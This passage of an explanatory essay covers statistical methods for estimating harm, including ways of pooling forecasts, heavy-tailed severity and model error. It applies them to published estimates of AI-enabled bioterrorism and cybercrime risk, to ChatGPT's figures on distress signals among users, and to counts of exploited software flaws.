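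He then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Low products are common because the other answers can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product is still 1.3% if the sixth answer is 100%.

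His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of all 5,000 products. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

Readers who replied to *'Dissolving' AI Risk* mostly accepted its distribution but not its headline figure of 1.6%. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%, six times as high. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulations had a risk above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%.

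Another reader used a bet to make the same point. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The average chance is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would refuse the bet.

The simulation did not lower the average. Because it draws the six answers independently, the average product should equal the product of the six average answers, which Bates calculated as 9.74%. (He attributes the small difference between the two to missing answers.) The earlier 18.7% was higher because he pooled the answers to each step using the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers near 100%. For example, answers of 99.9%, 99% and 50% average 83%, but their geometric mean of odds corresponds to 98%. The same method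 also lowered the last figure.

Bates borrowed the simulation from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. He quotes an illustration in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours. The mean is 5 billion, but it would not be surprising to see none, because the chance of seeing at least one civilisation is not proportional to their expected number. In Bates's model, however, multiplying the steps gives a probability, and if God flips a coin to decide whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk is the mean, 18%.

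Bates replied that any single number hides information that matters for planning. He compared it to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the risk of an electrical fire averages about 10% a year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by one particular electrician have a 50% risk and all others have a 1% risk. No house has a risk of 10%, so the first thing to do is find out who wired yours.

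He is right about this, and it is possible to calculate how much the information is worth. For an average of exactly 10%, the chance that Smith wired the house must be 18%. Suppose that a fire costs $300,000, and that rewiring costs $20,000 and lowers the risk to 1%. Over one year:

- Do nothing: 10% × $300,000 = $30,000
- Rewire without checking: $20,000 + 1% × $300,000 = $23,000
- Check, and rewire only if it was Smith: 18.4% × $20,000 + 1% × $300,000 = $6,700

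It is therefore worth paying up to about $16,000 to find out. If you can't find out, rewiring is the better choice, and the 10% average is enough to show that. If you had used the most likely risk, 1%, you would have chosen to do nothing.

Bates and the readers were partly answering different questions. The simulations suggest that the risk is probably below 3%, by a narrow margin, but the figure to multiply by the stakes, from the same simulations, is 9.65%.

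Even the first answer depends on what the spread of survey answers represents. Two respondents may both say 50%, one because she thinks the outcome really is a coin toss and the other because he thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless. The simulation treats both answers identically, so it measures how much people disagree, which may be a poor guide to how far apart the possible worlds are.

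Both figures also share the model's weaknesses. Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" if answers to different steps are correlated, and the model leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of the six steps. A few low answers also have a large effect on the geometric figure, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% when he removed outliers, including the lowest 10% of answers.

### Combining several forecasters

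One reason Bates gave for the geometric mean is that forecasters often use it to pool different people's opinions. The table applies three pooling methods to the estimates of five invented experts, who put the chance of a serious accident at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 20%.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.6% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Lowest forecast falls to one in a billion | 4.6% | 1% | 0.055% |
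| Highest forecast rises to 50% | 10.6% | 1% | 0.72% |

The values in the first row already differ by a factor of eight. The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest forecast, while one very low forecast can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. If anyone on the panel forecasts 0%, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other forecasts. Neither change affects the median.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If you believe that one expert has the right model but you don't know which, the average of their probabilities is the correct probability. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which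 adds up to less than 100%.

A reader replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly suggest that lottery tickets are a very good investment. But sometimes the person who disagrees is the only one who has looked something up, and then playing down that forecast would be a mistake. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether the outlier is wrong or better informed.

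Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the forecasts. Suppose two experts both started at 50%, each found separate evidence against the event, and both now say 25%. Each has evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Together that makes nine to one, so the combined probability should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25% on separate evidence, it should be 50%. All three methods would give 25% in both cases.

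On past forecasts, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the alternatives. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. They got the best results by also pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%, to correct for forecasters who were too cautious. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method by more than the gaps between methods.

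We can learn little about rare disasters from this evidence. The Metaculus comparison covered only forecasts between 1% and 99%, and mistakes about small probabilities barely change the squared error. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 0.1% raises the expected squared error by only 0.00008, but it understates the expected harm by a factor of ten.

For an expected total, the choice should depend on where the numbers come from. If they come from several incompatible models, of which one is roughly right, the arithmetic mean is appropriate. If they are different people's best guesses at the same rate, the geometric mean is a reasonable summary, but it is closer to a median than to an expected value. One of Bates's readers therefore recommended taking the geometric mean of people's estimates of each input, building a distribution around the results, and taking the arithmetic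 mean at the end. If the panel's figures were guesses at a yearly accident rate, their geometric mean would be 0.55%. An evaluator who thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction would multiply it by 2.7, from the log-normal table, and use 1.5%.

### Why percentiles don't add up

Someone who wants to be cautious may prefer a high percentile to the mean. This can work for a single quantity, but percentiles of different risks cannot simply be added.

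Suppose a company faces ten independent risks, each with a 4% chance of costing $1 million in a year. The 95th percentile of each loss is zero, because each has a 96% chance of costing nothing, so the ten percentiles add up to zero. But there is a 34% chance of at least one loss, and the 95th percentile of the total is $2 million. The medians also add up to zero. The means are $40,000 each, which add up to the correct expected total of $400,000. Means always add up correctly, even if the risks are correlated. The 95th percentiles would add up correctly if all the losses always rose and fell together, but they rarely do.

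Multiplication usually leads to the opposite error. Suppose an estimate is the product of four independent factors, each log-normal with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.1 to 10. Multiplying the four upper ends gives 10,000, but the 95th percentile of the product is only 100, because all four factors are unlikely to be high at once. The product has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 10,000, so an analyst who labelled that figure a 95th percentile would be far more cautious than she intended.

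To find a percentile of the total, an analyst has to combine the full distributions, usually by Monte Carlo simulation, and take the percentile from the result.

### When average severity has no limit

An expected total also requires the average severity, and for some kinds of harm this average may not exist. The sizes of some disasters roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event is larger than *x* is

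(*m* / *x*)^*α*

for any *x* above the minimum size *m*. The exponent *α* determines how quickly large events become rare. If *α* is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common. If *α* is 0.5, they are about a third as common.

When *α* is greater than 1, the mean is *αm*/(*α* − 1). When *α* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because the size of events grows at least as fast as their probability falls. Real harms have a limit, such as the number of people alive, so an analyst can set a cap and count any larger event as equal to it. The table shows the average number of deaths per event if the smallest event kills one person.

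| Exponent *α* | Cap of 1 million deaths | Cap of 8 billion deaths | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 15 | 24 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 179,000 | infinite |

The cap makes no practical difference when the exponent is 1.5, but when the exponent is 0.5, raising the cap from a million to eight billion multiplies the average by 90. The exponent matters even more than the cap, and it is hard to estimate from a short record because the largest events are the most likely to be missing.

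Averaging past events doesn't help. With an exponent of 0.5 and the higher cap, more than 99% of the expected deaths come from events that kill over a million people. Only one event in a thousand is that large, so a record of 100 events has a 90% chance of containing none. The average in such a record would typically be a few hundred deaths per event, far below the true average of 179,000. The median would be about four deaths, which doesn't reflect the rare large events at all.

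An analyst who uses a distribution like this should therefore state the cap and the exponent alongside the expected total, and show how the total changes as each one varies. Splitting the total at some event size, such as a million deaths, may also be more informative, because the evidence for smaller events is usually much better.

### The chance that the whole calculation is wrong

Every number so far depends on a model, and the model may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives only the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

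P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening if it is. The second term is then 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion. The total would still be about one in a million if the report's estimate were one in a trillion.

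A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying, though few such errors would overturn a paper's conclusion.

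Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

The collider's safety argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that stars and planets have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's own survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The argument's conclusion still held after they corrected it, as they found a very low risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

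This is why P(*X* | not *A*) is the weakest part of the method. It is the probability you would give the catastrophe if you had never seen the argument, and Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders we have very little idea what it is. With a 0.1% chance of a flaw, a value of 10% makes the overall risk one in 10,000, while a value of one in a million makes it about two in a billion. The result of one in a million therefore depends mostly on an assumed value. The method does show how much confidence a very low estimate requires. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a collider that might kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and somebody would have to justify that figure.

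One objection is that a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is fair for a moderate estimate, where the correction is small anyway. But an estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that nearly every alternative is higher. Another objection is that the argument could itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate that if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the probability is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

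A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the extra risk. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million cases, and the extra risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But multiplying the probabilities can understate the risk, as it can for failures of separately written programs, because two teams may rely on the same theory or data. If the second argument has a 10% chance of being flawed whenever the first is, the extra risk is one in 10 million.

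The same allowance belongs in an estimate of an AI system's harm rate. Suppose an extrapolation from tests gives one harm per billion conversations, or 0.01 a day for a chatbot with 10 million daily conversations. The evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the method has failed, perhaps because real users behave differently from the test, and that the rate would then be 1 in 100,000, as it was for an earlier model. The expected number is

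99% × 0.01 + 1% × 100 = 1.01 harms a day

This is about a hundred times the extrapolated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the method failed. The median is still 0.01. More test conversations of the same kind would make the extrapolation more precise but would hardly change the total. She would learn more by checking how far the method's earlier forecasts were from the rates developers later observed.

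## How do analysts get from a model's abilities to deaths or dollars per year?

Developers test what a model can do, such as whether it helps people complete a difficult laboratory procedure. To turn the result into deaths or dollars per year, an analyst also needs to know how many people would use that ability to do harm, how often they would try, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. Direct evidence on these numbers is scarce, so analysts combine statistics on similar events with expert judgement.

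### From a trial result to a yearly chance

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models only the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. Righetti first estimates the baseline risk without further AI progress, then considers a scenario in which a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a difficult virology procedure, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

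His model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × yearly attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success means overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. An attack counts as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. The table gives Righetti's central values for three groups. An arrow marks each value that the scenario changes. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

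| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

In total, there is one attack every 130 years at baseline and one every 18 years in the scenario. Righetti gives each attack about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. His simulations give nearly the same figures, 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). In his summary tables, he labels the operational figures as the share of people who are caught, but he uses them in the model as success rates.

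At baseline, three quarters of the attacks come from biology PhDs, who make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model. In the scenario, 61% come from science graduates. The number of capable people rises elevenfold in the simulations, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try.

The quality of the evidence varies a great deal between rows. The number of people comes from statistics on education and wealth. For laboratory success, Righetti asked experts and forecasters how the chance of success grows with effort, and combined their answers with estimates of how soon people give up. The median answers for a science graduate were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. About 32% of would-be attackers persist for three months, 16% for six and 8% for twelve, so a rough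 calculation is:

- 16% give up between three and six months × 0.8% = 0.13%
- 8% give up between six and twelve months × 3.5% = 0.28%
- 8% persist for at least a year × 7% = 0.56%

These add up to about 1%, and more than half of that comes from the most persistent 8%. To raise the total by ten percentage points, AI would have to help the many people who now give up within months.

The yearly attempt rate is the weakest input. Righetti estimated about 0.01 per million science graduates from past attempts with comparable weapons, and about 0.1 per million people from attempts to assassinate American presidents. Some survey answers were as high as 100. Public records probably miss many cases. They show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States for one poison, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions. His interval for science graduates runs from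 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100.

### Median deaths and expected deaths

Righetti reports 2,000 "expected deaths" a year at baseline, with a 90% interval of 146 to 35,000, and 14,000 in the scenario, with an interval of about 1,200 to 305,000. However, he also describes the figure of 2,000 as the median of his simulations. Multiplying his central values for the chance of an epidemic and the deaths it would cause gives a higher number:

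0.15% × 2.5 million deaths = 3,750 deaths a year

This product isn't the mean either, because it multiplies a median by a mean, or numbers close to them. Righetti's 90% interval for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. A log-normal distribution with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million, which is close to his 2.5 million. His 0.15% is close to a median, and multiplying it by the median of 1 million deaths gives 1,500, which is much nearer to his 2,000.

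An analyst can approximate the means from the published intervals, though this approximation is not Righetti's. The upper end of each interval for yearly deaths is about 250 times the lower end. If the distributions are log-normal, their means are about four times their medians by the formula given earlier, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 in the scenario. The scenario would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, that is about $440 billion instead of the $100 billion he reports.

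Applying the same assumption to the chance of an epidemic gives means of 0.35% and 2.6%. Multiplying these by 2.5 million deaths gives 8,600 and 65,000 deaths a year, so the two methods give similar results.

Both estimates could be wrong in the same way, because about half of a mean of 8,000 comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, and the interval shows where those outcomes begin but not how bad they get. Several of Righetti's inputs are probabilities, whose distributions stop at 100%, and this could make the true mean lower. He also notes that cutting off the log-normal for deaths per epidemic at 10 million would lower its mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. But the upper end of the scenario's interval is 22 times the median, while the lower end is only a twelfth of it, which suggests a longer upper tail than a log-normal has and therefore a higher mean. Averaging the simulation runs would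 be better than any of these approximations.

### How much depends on the largest epidemics

Righetti bases the deaths per epidemic on natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. At a yearly chance of 0.15%, these figures give the following expected totals:

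- With the largest epidemics: 1,500 to 6,750 deaths a year
- Without them: 600 to 1,650 deaths a year

There is little evidence about epidemics of that size. One of the sources fits a Pareto distribution to epidemics since 1600 and uses it to estimate how likely events larger than nearly all on record are. The subject experts in Righetti's survey thought that human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people were far less likely than this distribution implies. They may be right, but there are no data on such epidemics to test their view.

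Severity matters even more in a second scenario, where technology also makes the epidemics deadlier. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but median deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. For this scenario, Righetti enters 10 million deaths per epidemic, with an interval from 100,000 to 100 million. A log-normal with that interval would have a mean of about 29 million, so the expected total could be nearly three times as high, depending on how he treats the upper tail.

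### What other forecasters estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. They read a draft of his reasoning and estimated 5th and 95th percentiles for each input. After seeing what their inputs implied, they gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's. They then read each other's reasons and could revise their answers.

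| Median estimates | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti concludes that the reviewers' medians are similar to his own. This is true of the baseline and scenario estimates taken separately, given how wide the intervals are. The reviewers' interval for the scenario runs from 550 to 250,000 deaths a year. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the difference between the scenario and the baseline, which is 12,000 additional deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all reviewers and 2,000 for the experts. These differences are only roughly comparable, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another. This may also be why the experts' median chance of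 an epidemic triples while their median estimate of deaths rises by only 40%.

The agreement is weak evidence that Righetti's numbers are right, because the reviewers had seen them before giving their own. Even so, some reviewers' intervals for the same input did not overlap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger survey from 2025, whose participants did not see Righetti's estimates. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. One model had already done this by April 2025.

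These forecasts put a floor under expected deaths, because every epidemic that counts kills at least 100,000 people:

- Baseline: 0.3% × 100,000 = 300 deaths a year
- With the stated ability: 1.5% × 100,000 = 1,500 deaths a year

The expected total could be much higher than these floors. If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, the same forecasts would imply 7,500 and 37,500 deaths a year. The floors hold only if one accepts the median forecasts as probabilities.

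Righetti's 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% are for different events. Righetti includes epidemics as small as a tenth of the survey's minimum size, but only those caused by deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups. The survey also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups.

Safeguards greatly lowered the survey's risk forecasts. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult virology procedure, but at 0.4% if developers also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That lowers the floor on expected deaths from 1,250 to 400 a year. An estimate like Righetti's, for a model without safeguards, can therefore be far too high for the same model with them.

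### From benchmark scores to dollars

The method that Murray and colleagues propose can start from a benchmark score instead of a trial with human participants. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cybercrime in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The team selected nine combinations of attacker, target and method, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.
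2. Break each scenario into the four factors introduced earlier: attackers, attempts, success and damage. To estimate success, the team divides an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue.
3. Estimate a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from crime statistics, case studies and expert advice.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability for each factor. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench with 40 hacking exercises and BountyBench with 40 real software flaws, and ranked the tasks by difficulty.
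5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, analysts multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, each conditional on success in the stage before. In an invented example, an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, which is 1.8 times as often. If AI also attracts 50% more attackers, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7.

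Step five is a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor at each level of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five levels, one scenario needed up to 50 sets of these figures from each expert.

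Because this took so much work, the human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the team had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts. When they tested this approach on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

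Errors in the same direction compound when the factors are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the humans are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

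In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they used no AI. The estimates for AI that could solve every benchmark task were higher still. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts suggested that current AI might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline distributions were wide and skewed, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ones. Suppose a baseline is log-normal with an interval of 1 to 100 attacks, so its median is 10 and its mean is 27. An estimator who raises the median to 12 but narrows the interval to between 6 and 24 gets a mean of only 13, about half the baseline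 mean.

The human experts' distribution for total ransomware damage was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues think the experts may still have given too little weight to rare, extremely costly attacks, since such events are hard to judge intuitively. The researchers also assume in their models that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

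### When one input changes another

Righetti's scenario assumes that people who know AI could help them will try more often, so he doubles the attempt rate for everyone except biology PhDs. Using the central values from his table, the separate and combined effects are:

| What AI changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15% |
| Willingness to try | 0.19% |
| Ability | 0.68% |
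| Both | 1.13% |

An analyst who estimated the two effects separately and added them to the baseline would get 0.72%. The actual result is higher because the doubled attempt rate also applies to people AI has newly made capable. Some reviewers thought raising the attempt rate was too speculative and left it unchanged.

Laboratory success and operational success can also be linked, because the same people tend to be good at both. The operational figure should therefore be the success rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory.

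Righetti makes this adjustment by judgement. His evidence suggested that about 20% of people without a biology PhD would succeed operationally. He writes that he raised this to 50% for those who are capable in the laboratory, but his tables use 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline chance of an epidemic only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because biology PhDs account for most of it. The scenario's chance would rise from 1.1% to 2.0%.

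Uncertainty about two inputs can be linked as well. If experts have underestimated how many people could succeed, they may also have underestimated how many would try. For two log-normal inputs whose logarithms have a correlation of *ρ*,

mean of the product = product of the means × e^(*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms. Righetti's intervals for science graduates are 0.1% to 4% for laboratory success and 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of their product is 2.2 times what it would be if the inputs were independent. The median doesn't change, so an analyst who reports only medians would not notice the effect.

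The cyber models include some of this correlation. Each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. The simulation in Bates's essay mixed different people's answers, which removed the correlation between each person's answers.

Other factors in the calculation, such as better defences, lower the expected damage. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and, if nobody responded, would also double their success rate from 10% to 20%. Expected damage would then quadruple. If companies improve their defences and hold the success rate to 12%, expected damage rises by a factor of only 2.4.

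### Would experts do better to estimate the total directly?

Critics of the cyber models have suggested showing experts everything known about an AI system and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. The experts can then allow for how attackers and defenders would respond, and for possibilities that a fixed formula leaves out, such as a new kind of attack or a drastic government intervention. They can also use any knowledge of the system that benchmark scores don't capture. The critics add that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about the formula, and a simulation that uses only one formula doesn't show that disagreement.

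The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. They cite older studies in which breaking a problem into parts produced better estimates, but accept that these may not apply to AI. A single total also would not show defenders which stage of an attack to work on. The modellers concede that multiplying the parts may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain, and would like to check their models against direct estimates.

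Righetti's reviewers estimated the inputs to a model and also gave their own final judgements. Several of these judgements differed from what the reviewer's inputs implied, but overall Righetti found that the model approximated them well. This shows that modelling and direct judgement can agree, but not that either is accurate. The same people made both estimates, and they saw the model's result before giving their final judgement.

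The critics are probably right about the total when the largest uncertainties lie outside the formula, as they may for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders adapt quickly. A formula is more useful when new evidence concerns one input. If a trial found that AI enabled an extra 5% of science graduates to complete the procedure instead of an extra 10%, Righetti's laboratory success rate for that group would be 6% instead of 11%. With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 1.13% to 0.82%. Someone with only a direct estimate of the total would have to ask the experts again.

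## Which mistakes arise when rates are quoted as lump figures?

People who repeat a harm estimate often shorten it to one number, such as 1.2 million users or a one-in-five chance. They usually copy the number correctly but leave out the period, population or comparison it refers to. Readers then have to guess, and a wrong guess can throw off their estimate of the harm by a factor of ten or more.

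### A weekly share of users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious distress. The table lists its three pairs of figures.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
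| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. With that many users, a rate of 0.15% means about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, and a rate of 0.07% means about 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

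Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 gives 62.4 million, but this counts a person again for every week in which she shows signs. The number of people in a year would be 62.4 million only if nobody showed signs in more than one week, and it would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs every week. OpenAI published nothing about how often the same people recur, so the true number could be anywhere between 1.2 million and 62.4 million. An analyst who gave every user an independent 0.15% chance each week would get about 60 million, which is the mistake of applying an average rate to every user over a long period.

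Adding the three categories together also overcounts people, because OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one. The categories sum to 0.37% of users, or about 3 million people a week, but the number of different people is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because people who show signs of distress also write about other things. If people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs (0.01% ÷ 0.07%). The same division doesn't work for suicide, because the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

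An analyst has to multiply each share by the total it was measured on. Suppose the average user sends 35 messages a week (an invented figure), so that 800 million users send 28 billion. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, which would be 2.8 million. Multiplying the 28 billion messages by 0.07%, the share of users who show these signs, would give 19.6 million, seven times too many.

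None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some in distress. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to detect more real cases. To estimate harm, an analyst would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly, how often a bad response made things worse, and how often a good one helped.

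OpenAI published two results about the quality of responses, but neither shows how many people receive a bad one. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses complied with OpenAI's guidelines. It would be a mistake to multiply the other 9% by 1.2 million and report that 108,000 people a week receive a bad response, because OpenAI chose those conversations as likely to draw out bad responses and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The other result does come from ordinary use, where bad responses in such conversations fell by an estimated 65%. This could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so a total can't be calculated from it.

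### A flat share of a growing number

Organisations around the world had recorded over 100,000 new software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* gives a total of 48,196 for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%.

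A low and steady share sounds reassuring. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, and concludes that the volume of findings tells defenders very little about actual risk. The chance that attackers will exploit any one flaw is indeed small. But the number of exploited flaws is the share times the total:

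- 2025: 48,196 × 1.4% = 675
- 2026 to mid-November: 100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400

If the share is constant, the number of exploited flaws more than doubles along with the total.

The actual counts rose somewhat less. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in 2025. Clubic reports that the company had added 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November. The daily rate therefore rose 77%, from 2.4 to about 4.3. Over the same period, the share of flaws exploited fell from 1.8% to just under 1.4%, so someone who looked only at the share would conclude that the situation had improved by a quarter.

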